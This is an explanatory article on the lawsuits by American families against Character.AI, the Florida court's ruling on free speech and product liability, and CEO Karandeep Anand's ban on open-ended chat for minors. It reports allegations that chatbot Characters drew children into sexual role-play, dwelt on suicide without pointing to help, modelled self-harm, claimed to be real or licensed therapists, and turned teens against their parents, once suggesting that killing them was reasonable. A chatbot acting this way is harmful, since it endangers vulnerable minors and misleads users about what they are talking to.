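# The Character.AI lawsuits over harm to teenagers and Karandeep Anand's public response

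## The families' lawsuits and what they alleged

In the Character.AI lawsuits, American families sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, over the deaths and injuries of children who had used it. The first family sued in federal court in Florida in October 2024, and families in Texas, Colorado and New York followed over the next eleven months. All of them also sued the company's two founders and Google. Karandeep Anand became the company's chief executive in June 2025 and that autumn barred under-18s from open-ended chat, the free-form conversation with chatbots at the centre of the suits. Settlements later ended the family cases without a finding of liability, so the accounts of the app's effect on each child remain allegations.

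### The app and its makers

Character.AI lets people chat by text or voice with "Characters", chatbot personas that imitate fictional people, celebrities, tutors or therapists. Each Character's replies are generated word by word by a large language model, an AI system trained on text. The app is free, and a $9.99 monthly subscription buys faster responses and extra features. People had downloaded it more than 10 million times by November 2024, according to the background section of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a ruling by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida in the first of the suits.

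Anyone can make a Character. The complaint that opened *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024) describes the steps. The user provides a name, a picture, a one-line tagline, a description of up to 500 characters, a greeting that opens each conversation, and a longer "definition" that usually contains sample dialogue. The user then makes the Character public, keeps it private, or shares it by link. Creators can see how many people have talked to their Character but cannot read the conversations. Users can also write a persona for themselves, which affects how Characters respond to them.

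The company and the families disagreed about who writes a Character's replies. The company's spokesperson, Cassie Lawrence, pointed out to The Washington Post, for its article *A teen contemplating suicide turned to a chatbot* (2025), that users generate almost all the chatbots. The families answered that a user writes only the greeting and the company's model produces everything after it. Garcia's side tested this in June 2024 from an account registered to a 13-year-old. The tester built a Character instructed never to kiss anyone, and within a few exchanges it described kissing the tester. Another Character, instructed never to tell stories, told one on request. Two trials are a small sample, but authorship mattered legally because federal law (Section 230) generally shields online services from liability for content that other people supply. The families wanted the replies to count as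 the company's own.

The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on conversational language models at Google. They left to start Character Technologies in November 2021 and launched the app in September 2022. Google licensed the company's model and rehired both men in a $2.7 billion deal in August 2024, weeks before the first suit. The families also sued Google, and at first its parent Alphabet, alleging that Google had helped build a product whose dangers its own staff had flagged. Google's spokesperson told The Washington Post that the two companies were "completely separate" and that Google had never designed or managed Character.AI's models.

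### Megan Garcia's suit in Florida

Megan Garcia, a lawyer in Orlando, sued in the Middle District of Florida on 22 October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide on 28 February 2024. (The court's ruling misprints the year as 2025.) The Social Media Victims Law Center, a firm that brings product-liability cases against technology companies, represented her together with the Tech Justice Law Project.

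Garcia alleged that Sewell began using the app in April 2023, just after he turned 14, and talked mostly with Characters based on *Game of Thrones*, especially one named for Daenerys Targaryen. By early summer he had withdrawn to his bedroom and left the junior varsity basketball team. His school cited him six times for lateness. He paid for the subscription with money on his cash card that was meant for snacks. His parents found him a therapist, who saw him five times in November and December 2023 and diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. After trouble at school in February 2024, they took away his phone. He found it five days later and went back to the app shortly before he died.

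In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Garcia alleged that Characters drew Sewell into sexual role-play even though he had mentioned his age in chats. She also alleged that when he wrote of suicidal thoughts, the Daenerys Character kept returning to the subject and did not refer him to anyone who could help.

Garcia's main claims were in strict product liability, which makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product without proof that it was careless. She alleged that Character.AI's design made it dangerous and that the company failed to warn children and parents. She also claimed negligence, which does require proof of carelessness, and negligence per se, which instead requires the breach of a statute, here the laws against sexual abuse and solicitation of minors. Other claims were for wrongful death, loss of her son's companionship, intentional infliction of emotional distress,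 and violation of Florida's law on deceptive trade practices. A claim of unjust enrichment covered the subscription fees and data the company had gained from her son, Sewell. She also wanted the company to stop using his data to train its models.

The defendants filed motions to dismiss, which ask a judge to end a case early. In deciding them, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. The court's May 2025 ruling let the case continue, and its long account of Sewell's last year therefore repeats Garcia's allegations but does not establish them as fact. In July 2025 Sewell's father, Sewell Setzer Jr., joined as a plaintiff, and the amended complaint dropped Alphabet.

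### The Texas families

On 9 December 2024, the same lawyers filed *A.F. v. Character Technologies* (2024) in the Eastern District of Texas for two families, whom the complaint identifies by initials. A.F. sued on behalf of her son J.F., aged 17, and A.R. on behalf of her daughter B.R., aged 11.

J.F. has what the complaint calls high-functioning autism. He started using Character.AI at 15, around April 2023, without his parents' knowledge. They alleged that within months he had almost stopped talking, lost twenty pounds and begun to have panic attacks. When they cut his screen time, he threatened to report them for child abuse, and when his mother, A.F., took his phone in October 2023, he punched, kicked and bit her. The family consulted a psychologist and other therapists, and A.F. looked into inpatient care. In November 2023, she found a message on his phone urging a younger sibling to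 download the app, which she believes caused the changes in him.

The chats she recovered came from several Characters. The family alleged that one introduced J.F. to self-harm by describing its own, and he later told his mother that the app had taught him to do it. When he told a Character that he planned to show his parents his injuries, it replied that they did not sound like people who would care. According to the complaint, another suggested that killing his parents might be a reasonable response to their limits on his screen time. A Character presented as a psychologist suggested that his parents had robbed him of his childhood.

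The passage about B.R. is much less detailed and quotes no chats. An older child showed her the app at a youth group when she was nine, and she used it for almost two years before her mother found out in October 2024. Her mother alleged that sexualised conversations led B.R. to develop sexualised behaviour too early.

The Texas families repeated most of Garcia's legal theories and went further on some. They accused Google of aiding and abetting, which means knowingly giving substantial help to another party's wrongful act. They invoked the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which requires parental consent before a company collects data from children under 13. Their negligence per se claim covered unlicensed therapy and, in J.F.'s case, incitement to violence. They asked the court to take Character.AI offline until the company could show it had fixed the defects.

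### Three more suits in September 2025

Families filed the third group of lawsuits in federal courts in Colorado and New York on 15 and 16 September 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI, Google Sued Again Over Chatbot Harm to Children* (2025). The Social Media Victims Law Center (2025) announced all three suits on 16 September.

Cynthia Montoya and William Peralta sued in the District of Colorado over their daughter Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old honour-roll student from Thornton. Juliana died by suicide on 8 November 2023, almost four months before Sewell, though her parents' suit came later. She had downloaded the app that August and confided in a Character called Hero, modelled on a video game. Police noted in their report that Character.AI was open on her phone, but Montoya thought the app had something to do with Disney characters and anime. Her parents did not learn until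 2025 that Juliana had told Hero about her suicidal thoughts. They alleged that the app neither directed her to help nor ended the conversations, and that it weakened her ties to her family.

A New York mother sued in the Northern District of New York on behalf of her daughter, "Nina", a pseudonym. The law firm gave Nina's age as 15, while the newspaper reported it as 14. Her mother knew about the app and considered it a creative-writing tool. The complaint describes sexual role-play and Characters that told Nina her mother was mistreating her. In December 2024 the mother read about Sewell's death and permanently blocked the app. Nina then attempted suicide and spent five days in intensive care. She survived and no longer uses Character.AI.

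The second Colorado suit concerned "T.S.", aged 13, who needed a smartphone for a medical condition. Her parents had blocked internet access with Google's Family Link controls and vetted every app she requested. In August 2025 they discovered that she had used Character.AI anyway and had obscene conversations with its Characters. Nina's family and their lawyers emphasized the app's age rating in Google's Play store, which they called fraudulent. Google replied that the International Age Rating Coalition, not Google, sets those ratings.

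### From design to injury

The families alleged that the company designed Characters to seem human, which led children to depend on them. They said the Characters then gave the children sexual or self-harm content and turned them against their families, with no effective age check or warning to prevent this. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

Humanlike design is the easiest allegation to prove because anyone can see it on the screen. Characters show the three dots of a person typing, stutter and write "Uhm", and many insist when asked that they are real people. As evidence that the founders knew the effect of such design, Garcia cited a Google research paper whose authors included Shazeer and De Freitas. According to the paper, users extend social expectations to humanlike systems even when they know that no human is there. The complaint in *Garcia v. Character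 Technologies* also lists alternatives, including removing first-person pronouns and hesitations, making disclaimers more prominent and restricting explicit material to adults. A defendant could fairly answer that an app can hardly offer role-play without "I" or "me", but the adults-only restriction is harder to oppose.

The best evidence of dependence is what the children wrote at the time. Sewell wrote in his journal that he could not go a day without the Daenerys Character and that both of them became depressed when apart. Nina wrote in a letter that the bots had made her feel loved. The evidence for J.F. is his parents' account of his rages, a photograph of his mother's injuries, and his own statement that he would return to the app at the first chance. None of this establishes whether the app made the children unhappy or they retreated into it because they were already unhappy.

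The allegations about what the Characters said rest on chat logs, which are incomplete. Users can edit a Character's replies, and some of Sewell's excerpts are labelled "edited", but his mother could not recover the originals. A.F. had only what she could capture from one phone; J.F. refused to unlock his tablet, and the company held the rest. The logs also contain passages that help the defence. One Character made J.F. promise not to hurt himself again and advised him to call a hotline first. Reporters for The Washington Post read 300 pages of Juliana's chats and found that Hero had encouraged her to keep her therapy appointment. In their complaint, her parents acknowledge that Hero suggested she tell people about her feelings, but allege that it also kept drawing her back to the app. When she wrote about suicide, Hero objected but offered to work through it with her, and no person learned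 of the danger.

J.F.'s suit has the most direct evidence of isolation, in exchanges where the chatbot called his parents controlling and talked him out of seeking their help. Isolation was harder for Juliana's parents to show. Montoya said the app was the only place where her daughter had expressed a wish to die, but Juliana had also posted about her mental health on Discord and TikTok, and one post appeared to refer to suicide. Montoya found those posts only much later.

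The allegations about age checks and warnings are more concrete. Apple's store rated the app 12+ until the summer of 2024. J.F.'s parents had set his device to refuse anything rated higher, so the rating let Character.AI through without a request for permission. This is among the clearest causal links in these complaints. Nina's mother blocked the app once she read about a death, which suggests that an earlier warning could have changed what she did. B.R.'s case supports the allegations less well, because her own complaint presumes that she registered as older than she was. Stopping her would have required age assurance, meaning methods that estimate or check whether a user is an adult, rather than a simple question about age.

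The cause of the teenagers' injuries would have been the hardest-fought issue at trial. Sewell's therapist, who did not know about Character.AI, blamed social media. The defence could have used that opinion, and the family could have replied that the therapist lacked the most important fact. J.F. had struggled at school before the pandemic, although his parents say he then thrived in homeschooling until the summer of 2023. Montoya had recognised that Juliana was struggling and booked the therapist before anyone in the family knew about Hero. In each case the parents describe a decline after their child began using the app. That timing is a reason to investigate, but a jury would have needed expert testimony to separate the app's effects from those of everything else in a teenager's life.

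Garcia's lawyers addressed causation in September 2025, when they opposed Shazeer's renewed attempt to leave the case. They argued that causation is normally a question for the fact-finder at trial, not for a motion to dismiss. They wrote that their strongest evidence was a message Sewell sent to the Character minutes before his death. The text of the message is redacted in the public copy of the filing.

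### The company's first replies and Garcia's testimony

Character Technologies announced a pop-up one day after Garcia sued, according to The Washington Post. The pop-up directs users who mention suicide or self-harm to a national crisis line. The app was then about two years old, and Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and Google had shown such messages for years. The Texas families cited the new guardrails, which they date to the day Garcia sued, as proof that protection had been easy all along. Federal evidence rules would have limited that argument at trial. They do not let a jury treat a later fix as proof of a defect, though a judge may admit it to show that the fix was feasible if the maker disputes this.

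Character.AI announced more safety measures in December 2024, days after the Texas suit. It had developed a separate model for teenagers to steer them away from "sensitive or suggestive content", Axios reported in *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit*. It was also adding reminders that Characters are not real and a notice that would appear after an hour-long session. Teenagers would eventually be unable to dismiss the notice. Jerry Ruoti, the head of trust and safety, said parental controls were coming. Dominic Perella, the interim chief executive and former general counsel, described the business as entertainment, in which a model ought to be "fun to talk to". He wanted the app to be both engaging and safe. Those aims conflict most directly in the long, affectionate conversations that the families complained of, and teenagers could still have such conversations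 under the December measures. Parents still had no clear way to know that a child was using the app unless the child told them or they saw it on the device.

Character.AI took a harder line in court, moving in January 2025 to dismiss Garcia's case and arguing that the First Amendment protects what its chatbots produce.

Garcia testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 September 2025, the day her lawyers announced the three new suits. In her written statement, *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she described the chatbots' conduct towards Sewell as grooming and sexual abuse and accused the founders of putting speed before safety. She said her lawyers had read what Sewell wrote in his last minutes, but she had not, because Character Technologies claimed those messages as confidential trade secrets. She told the senators that a company should never be able to claim a dead child's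 final messages as its property.

She asked Congress to give parents access to their children's data and to preserve state product-liability law, which her own suit depended on. She also wanted Congress to ban "romantic or sensual" chatbot output for children, require age assurance, safety testing and crisis protocols, and state clearly that the First Amendment is no defence for exploiting children through AI products.

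## How the Florida court ruled on free speech, product liability and Google

Judge Anne Conway, a senior federal judge in Orlando, let most of Garcia's suit go forward in a 49-page ruling filed on 21 May 2025. Because Character Technologies, its founders and Google had moved to dismiss, Conway took Garcia's factual allegations as true and decided only whether they made each claim plausible. She did not have to accept legal conclusions presented as facts.

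The *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida deals mainly with the defendants' arguments that the First Amendment barred every claim and that Character.AI was a service and therefore outside product-liability law. Section 230 played no part in the ruling.

### Whether a chatbot's replies are speech

Character Technologies argued that its users, as listeners, had a First Amendment right to receive the Characters' output. According to the ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides*, the company compared the case to a 1980s suit against the singer Ozzy Osbourne by parents who blamed one of his songs for their son's suicide.

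Conway first considered whether Character Technologies could rely on its users' rights. Normally a litigant can rely on other people's rights only if it has a close relationship with them and something hinders them from protecting their own interests. Courts relax this rule for sellers. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), for example, the Supreme Court let a beer vendor challenge an Oklahoma law that set a higher buying age for men than for women. Conway thought Character Technologies was in a similar position because Garcia wanted to restrict what it could distribute, so she let the company rely on its users' rights.

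Character.AI still had to show that its chatbots' replies were speech. Its lawyers compared the app's Characters to computer-controlled figures in video games and to people on social media, because courts have protected interactions with both. Conway replied that the defendants had to explain how the app resembled those media. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music, and through the player's interaction with a virtual world. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it treated a social media site's selection of other people's posts as the site's own expression. Conway concluded from these cases that speech has to be expressive. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

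Garcia's lawyers had proposed a test of whether someone intended to convey a message. Conway agreed with the company that courts designed this test for conduct, such as burning a flag. She still wanted to know where the expression in a chatbot's reply came from, and turned to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*.

Barrett wrote that if a platform's owners write an algorithm to remove posts that take a particular position, the algorithm carries out the owners' own expressive choice. She asked whether a human being still makes the expressive choice if the owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and a large language model decides which posts are hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output was more like the AI tool's decisions, and she was "not prepared to hold" that it is speech "at this stage".

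Conway ruled that the companies had failed to show at an early stage that free-speech protections barred the suit, as Reuters' *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother over suicide* (2025) correctly reports. Many accounts turned this into a ruling that chatbots have no protection. The full headline of Kate Payne's Associated Press report, *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments* (2025), gives that impression, although the first sentence adds "at least for now". *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, a case page by Tech Justice Law, one of the groups representing Garcia, says the judge concluded that chatbot output lacks the human intent that speech requires. On the other side, the technology trade group NetChoice described a ruling that the First Amendment does not protect AI output. Conway held neither of these things. The companies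 could have tried again at summary judgment, when a judge looks at the evidence, but the case settled first.

### The critics of the speech ruling

The law professor Eric Goldman objected in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that stringing words together is speech, and added that Barrett's concurrence is not binding law. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, agreed in a brief it offered to the court in June 2025. FIRE (2025) answered Barrett's question by arguing that developers code, train and fine-tune a model to produce the output they want, and users steer it with their prompts. A reply therefore carries human expression from both, even if no person picked the words.

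This argument is persuasive about a Character's general manner, which Garcia herself blamed on the company's design, but less so about a particular reply that nobody at the company foresaw or wanted. If the replies are the developers' expression, it is also harder for the company to attribute them to the users who create Characters. Goldman suggested that the defendants may have emphasised listeners' rights so that they could avoid taking a position on who publishes the replies. That would keep other defences open, for instance in defamation suits. But he thought this approach gave up some of their strongest First Amendment arguments, and he was uneasy about a right to receive material when the listener had allegedly become addicted to it and harmed himself.

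The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, found a gap in Conway's reasoning in *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025). Conway had accepted that the case concerned users' right to receive speech, but the paper points out that Barrett was discussing whether a platform makes an editorial choice when software sorts or removes other people's posts. This is the most serious of the criticisms, because a reader's interest in a text does not obviously depend on a human having chosen each word. Conway could have answered that a right to receive speech requires some speech to receive, and that speech needs a human source, but she did not spell that out.

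Garcia's side had argued that the company could not invoke its users' rights and that the chatbot's replies were not speech. Conway rejected the first argument and left the second open. In her Senate testimony, Garcia made a different argument, that an adult who sent a child the same sexual messages would be in prison. That argument works even if the replies are speech, since the First Amendment does not protect all speech. It could have become important if Conway had later ruled that the replies were speech.

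### The line between the app and its ideas

Strict liability in Florida requires a defective "product", but the legal summary that the state's courts follow does not define the word. The summary's examples are tangible things such as cars, water heaters and chairs. Courts generally refuse to treat ideas, words and images as products, and plaintiffs have lost product-liability suits over violent video games and *Dungeons & Dragons* books. Courts disagree about whether social media platforms are products.

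Conway relied on a Florida case in which a person hit by a Lyft driver claimed that the company's app had distracted the driver. The state court treated the app as a product because the claim arose from a defect in it, not from any idea it conveyed. Conway likewise treated Character.AI as a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

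The missing age check is clearly a matter of product design, since a company can check ages whatever its chatbots write. Conway listed it with the lack of reporting tools, the Characters' human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent content.

Conway's test would rule out a claim that a Character's sexual remarks were themselves defective, because the remarks are content. But she reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", so Garcia could use the remarks as evidence of the harm that followed when the app admitted a 14-year-old and gave him no way to filter what he saw. The same remarks supported Garcia's negligence per se claim, which relied on a Florida law against simulating sexual activity live online for a viewer under 16. Conway let that claim continue because neither side had properly argued whether text messages can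 count as such a simulation.

The Characters presented as therapists mattered mainly to Garcia's claim under Florida's law on deceptive trade practices, which does not depend on whether the app is a product. She had to identify a deceptive act and show that it caused actual damage. She cited Characters labelled "Psychologist" or "Therapist" and described as experts in particular treatments. Conway accepted these as specific examples of deceptive conduct, but noted that Garcia never alleged that Sewell believed the therapist Characters held licences. The claim survived because Garcia alleged that he believed Characters were real.

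Goldman called the distinction between defects and ideas illusory, because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. The Characters' mannerisms support his argument, since a written stutter is both a design choice and part of the text. The lack of an age check is a weaker example for him, because an age check happens before any conversation begins. Goldman separately argued that the First Amendment forbids the government to require age checks online, but the Supreme Court weakened that argument in June 2025 by upholding a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify users' ages.

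### What survived

Conway let Garcia proceed with her claims for strict liability, negligence, negligence per se, deceptive trade practices, unjust enrichment and wrongful death. On negligence, the defendants argued that they had no special relationship with Sewell and therefore no duty of care. Garcia claimed that the company's control of the app created such a relationship, but Conway found no authority for this. She still found that the defendants owed a duty, because by releasing Character.AI they had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control.

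The defendants objected to the failure-to-warn claim because Garcia had not described any habit of reading warnings or restricting her son's technology. Conway knew of no rule that required this. She found it sufficient that Garcia had alleged she would have kept Sewell off the app if she had known the dangers.

Conway dismissed Garcia's claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress and did not allow her to rewrite it. Florida courts require extreme conduct, typically including offensive physical contact, and all the conduct here took place online. The conduct also had to target Garcia, or take place in her presence if it targeted her child, but she did not know about the conversations at the time.

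### Google's part in the app

Garcia's case against Google goes back to events before Character Technologies was founded. Shazeer and De Freitas had developed LaMDA, a conversational language model, at Google and wanted to release it in 2021. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies, but encouraged them to keep working on the technology. Garcia alleged that they began their startup while still working at Google and that the model behind Character.AI was "invented and initially built at Google". In May 2023, Google began supplying the startup with cloud computing, including specialised chips, in exchange for a note convertible into shares. The $2.7 billion licensing and rehiring deal followed in August 2024.

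Garcia's first theory was that Google had made a component of a defective product. A component maker is liable if its part is defective and causes the harm, or if it substantially participates in building the part into the product and this creates a defect that causes the harm. Conway said that the app's use of technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public, would not make Google a supplier. But Garcia had also alleged that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing power. She identified the model's humanlike character as the defect.

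Google's spokesperson, José Castañeda, denied to Payne that Google had created "any component part" of the app. Shazeer supported much of that defence in an August 2025 declaration, which Garcia attached to her Senate testimony. He said the new model drew on research he had published at Google but contained none of its trade secrets, proprietary code or proprietary data. Until March 2023 the startup had bought most of its computing power from Microsoft and Oracle, and it chose Google Cloud after considering another provider. Shazeer was a defendant, so his account needed testing. But the app had been public for about eight months before the cloud agreement, so it is hard to argue that it depended on Google's chips from the start. Google did supply computing during most of the ten months that Sewell used the app.

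Garcia's other theory was that Google aided and abetted Character Technologies. She had to show that Character Technologies committed a wrong and that Google substantially assisted it and actually knew of it, not just that Google should have known. Conway inferred knowledge from internal Google research on the dangers of its models, including a warning that users might "ascribe too much meaning" to generated text. This was the weaker part of her reasoning because the warnings concerned LaMDA. Goldman noted that later fixes by either company could have removed the basis for inferring that Google knew of a defect in Character.AI.

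*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) was the obvious obstacle to the assistance claim against Google. In that case, the Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for an Islamic State attack merely because the group had used their platforms. The companies had opened those platforms to everyone and treated the group's posts like any others. Conway distinguished Google's cloud services because Garcia alleged that Google offered them only to sophisticated customers and tailored them to Character Technologies' needs. Goldman thought these allegations, too, might look different once there was evidence. He also worried that the component theory could make any company that supplies a language model strictly liable for other firms' products.

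### The refused appeal

Defendants who lose a motion to dismiss in federal court usually have to wait until the end of the case to appeal. A judge can allow an earlier appeal on a controlling and debatable question of law if the answer could end the case sooner. Character Technologies asked for an early appeal on the speech question. FIRE and NetChoice supported the request, as did two digital-rights groups, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2025). FIRE argued that early rulings on new technology can shape the law for decades, and that a decision for the company might end the whole suit.

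Conway turned down four requests to file amicus briefs, saying they would not help her decide, according to Mealey's *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025). She then refused to allow an immediate appeal. MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025) reports her reasons. The suit would continue even if the company won the appeal, and the question was not purely one of law because the appeals court would have to analyse Garcia's factual allegations.

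### The founders' challenge to jurisdiction

Shazeer and De Freitas also argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them because they had no personal ties to the state. Garcia conceded that the ordinary rules did not give the court jurisdiction. She relied instead on an exception that lets a court attribute a company's contacts with the state to owners who are its "alter ego". She had to show that the founders dominated Character Technologies so completely that it had no independent existence, that they used the corporate form for an improper purpose, and that this misuse caused the injury. Conway thought Garcia's allegations could conceivably support the theory, so she denied the founders' motions but let them file again after 90 days, during which Garcia could gather evidence.

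Both founders renewed their motions in August 2025. Shazeer described a functioning company with a board, outside accountants, about 150 employees by the time he left, and nearly $200 million from investors. Garcia's lawyers answered that he had been chief executive, chairman, sole director and majority shareholder, and had created the company to escape Google's safeguards. But Shazeer said he became a minority shareholder when a funding round closed in about March 2023, before Sewell started using the app that April. The two sides also disputed whether the exception applies when the company is based outside Florida, as Character Technologies is. The Texas families made a similar alter-ego argument, according to MLex's *Character.AI co-founders can be sued in Texas for harming children, parents argue* (2025).

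Jonathan Capriel's *Character.AI Exec Can't Exit Teen's Suicide Suit, Mom Argues* (5 December 2025) reports Garcia's argument that a co-founder should remain in the case, not a ruling. The timeline in Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* shows no decision on the renewed motions before the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

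## What Karandeep Anand said and changed as chief executive

Karandeep Anand became chief executive in June 2025, a month after Conway let Garcia's suit go forward. He had worked at Microsoft for 15 years and Meta for six, and had then been president of Brex, a financial technology company. He had also advised Character.AI's board for nine months and helped shape its product strategy, according to People Matters' *Character.AI names Karandeep Anand as CEO*, so he began advising the board around September 2024, just after Google rehired the founders and just before Garcia sued. Dominic Perella, the interim chief executive, became chief legal officer.

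The families sued Character.AI's founders but did not sue Anand. Juliana Peralta and Sewell Setzer had died before he had any role at the company. But three of the suits were filed in September 2025, about three months after he became chief executive.

### A promise of lighter filters

Anand introduced himself to users in June 2025 with a letter, which People Matters reprints in full. Most of it describes features he planned to launch within 60 days, such as better memory, easier search and an archive for old Characters. He also promised to make the app's safety filter "less overbearing", because it too often blocked harmless material, and added that the company cared deeply about safety. He told users he knew "how deep a connection" they felt to their Characters, but he did not mention the lawsuits or teenagers. Teenagers used a separate, more restricted model, so it is unclear from the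 letter whether the looser filter would apply to them.

CNN interviewed him on 3 July about his plans and young people's safety. He said a filter that censors mentions of blood in vampire role-play was overbearing, which is a reasonable complaint from adult users. He was confident in the safety measures the company had added since the first suits, but said it could "never let the guard off". At the time, the app still did not check the birthdates people gave when they signed up. It also offered a Character called "Therapist" that described itself as licensed, beside a disclaimer that it was not.

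In August, Wired asked Anand whether he worried that his six-year-old daughter, who loved the app, might form human-like bonds with chatbots. He said the app was clearly labelled as role-play and entertainment, so users would "never start going deep into that conversation" believing they had a real companion. Maggie Harrison Dupré quotes this answer in the Futurism article *Character.AI, Accused of Driving Teens to Suicide, Says It Will Ban Minors* and calls the ban that followed a 180-degree turn. Anand's answer relies heavily on disclaimers, and the Google research that Garcia cited against the founders gives reason to doubt that disclaimers are enough.

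### How the company withdrew chat

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. Until then, users aged 13 to 17 could talk to a limited range of Characters. The company immediately capped their chat at two hours a day and planned to lower the cap to zero in steps. Users of all ages spent an average of 70 to 80 minutes a day on the platform, according to TIME, so the two-hour cap would have affected mainly the heaviest users. After the deadline, teenagers could no longer create or talk to chatbots but could still read their old conversations, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*.

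In place of chat, the company offered teenagers videos, stories and "streams", in which two Characters interact. Some of these features dated from June. Teenagers could also turn old chats into short audio and video stories. Anand insisted to Mashable that sexual or violent material missed by the filters would not carry over into these stories. He told the BBC that guided role-play would be "far safer" than an open-ended bot. Nomisha Kurian, an AI safety researcher also interviewed by the BBC, agreed that the change helped to separate creative play from more personal exchanges. The families had complained most about those personal exchanges.

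The ban depended on several layers of age checks. According to The Verge, an in-house model estimated the age of every new and existing user, partly from the types of Characters they chose to talk to. The model also considered other activity on the site and outside data, such as whether the user had a verified adult account on another platform. The company also used software from Persona, an identity-verification startup. It moved anyone it took for a minor to the teenage version of the app. Anand told TechCrunch that the company would use facial recognition and identity documents if the other tools failed. Users who disputed the result could prove their age to an outside firm.

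This system is better at correcting mistakes about adults than about teenagers, because an adult misclassified as a teenager will notice at once and has a reason to appeal, while a misclassified teenager has every reason to keep quiet. The model also assesses accounts, which can be shared. Anand told TIME that his daughter, who was too young for an account, used the app through his, under his supervision. The model could classify a child who uses a parent's account unsupervised as an adult.

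Later descriptions of the app don't establish how well the age checks worked. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, says that under-18s can no longer hold open-ended chats, but this describes the rule rather than its enforcement. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, warns that users enter their own date of birth and can easily fake it, but it describes the ban as still in progress, so the warning probably concerns the earlier system. In 2026 Anand said that users had to be "age-verified 18 and above" to chat. Under the October plan, adults whom the model classified as adults would not have had to verify their age, so either the company had tightened its checks or Anand was using "verified" loosely.

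### The reasons Anand gave

Anand's explanations for the ban varied between interviews. He told Bloomberg on 28 October, the day before the announcement, that long, open-ended chats had "unknown aspects" and that nobody knew "whether they're good or bad". He also said the company would eventually have made the change anyway. The interview appears in The Star's *Character.AI to ban children under 18 from talking to its chatbots* (2025). In Mashable's *Character.AI* (2025), he denied that the ban was a response to specific safety concerns. He cited OpenAI's acknowledgement, after a teenage user's suicide, that long conversations can become unpredictable.

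Anand told The New York Times that the ban was "a very bold step" and declined to comment on the lawsuits. eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* reports that he told CNBC he hoped the ban "raises the bar for everybody else". In the BBC's *Character.ai to ban teens from talking to its AI chatbots*, he presented the ban as continuing the company's existing approach to safety.

TIME asked him in November what had led to the ban. He said its timing had nothing to do with the lawsuits and stressed that Garcia had sued before he was chief executive. She did, although by his company's account he was already advising the board at the time. He attributed the decision partly to new research on the long-term effects of chatbots, including work by OpenAI and Anthropic on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users and agree with them.

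In its written announcement, the company gave different reasons, citing news reports and questions from regulators about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". Dupré pointed out that the announcement mentioned neither the lawsuits nor any internal safety research. The missing research is more telling. A company has legal reasons to leave out lawsuits, but Character.AI had three years of conversations with its own users, and Anand cited other companies' findings. The company did apologize in the announcement to the teenagers who were about to lose their chats.

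Online safety advocates, including the Heat Initiative, had tested the app with accounts registered to minors and logged hundreds of harmful interactions. A spokesperson also told Mashable that the company's safety team had reviewed their report, concluded that some of the conversations broke its rules, and adjusted its filters. Anand may have been right that these failures did not cause the ban, but the company knew about them when he announced it.

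The law firm Morrison Foerster doubted that safety was the whole explanation and suggested that, given the timing, "Lawyers have entered the chat". The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating Character.AI and other chatbot companies, and California had just passed a law on companion chatbots. On 28 October, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal announced a bill to keep such chatbots away from minors. Andy Burrows, who runs the Molly Rose Foundation, a British charity named after a 14-year-old who took her own life, told the BBC that Character.AI seemed to be acting before regulators forced it to.

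Anand's best evidence that the decision was independent is his statement in TechCrunch's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids* (2025) that the company had been building alternatives to chat for almost seven months, which would mean it started before the September lawsuits. The company had also lost many of its under-18 users after earlier restrictions, so a ban would drive away fewer users than before. But he had given no hint of a ban in June, when he promised users richer Characters and lighter filters, or in August, when he defended the app's disclaimers. The most likely explanation is that the company was already moving away from chat and that outside pressure determined when teenagers would lose it.

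Anand was also inconsistent about whether the ban was permanent. He told Mashable that no user backlash would change the decision. Weeks later he told TIME that once the technology had improved enough, "we will bring those experiences back".

### Praise and doubts

Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families and founder of the Social Media Victims Law Center, praised Character.AI, saying he had not seen a company "take responsibility in this manner" in 30 years of litigation. He added that chatbot developers still had to answer for what they had already done. His client Megan Garcia called the age checks "meaningless without transparency" about how they would work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025). Her objection was reasonable because the ban depended on a model that outsiders could not examine.

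Meetali Jain of the Tech Justice Law Project, who also represents families, called the ban a good first step that the company should have taken before launching the app. She objected that it left in place the design features that make people emotionally dependent on Characters, and said adults are vulnerable to these too. She expected the next wave of lawsuits to concern adults.

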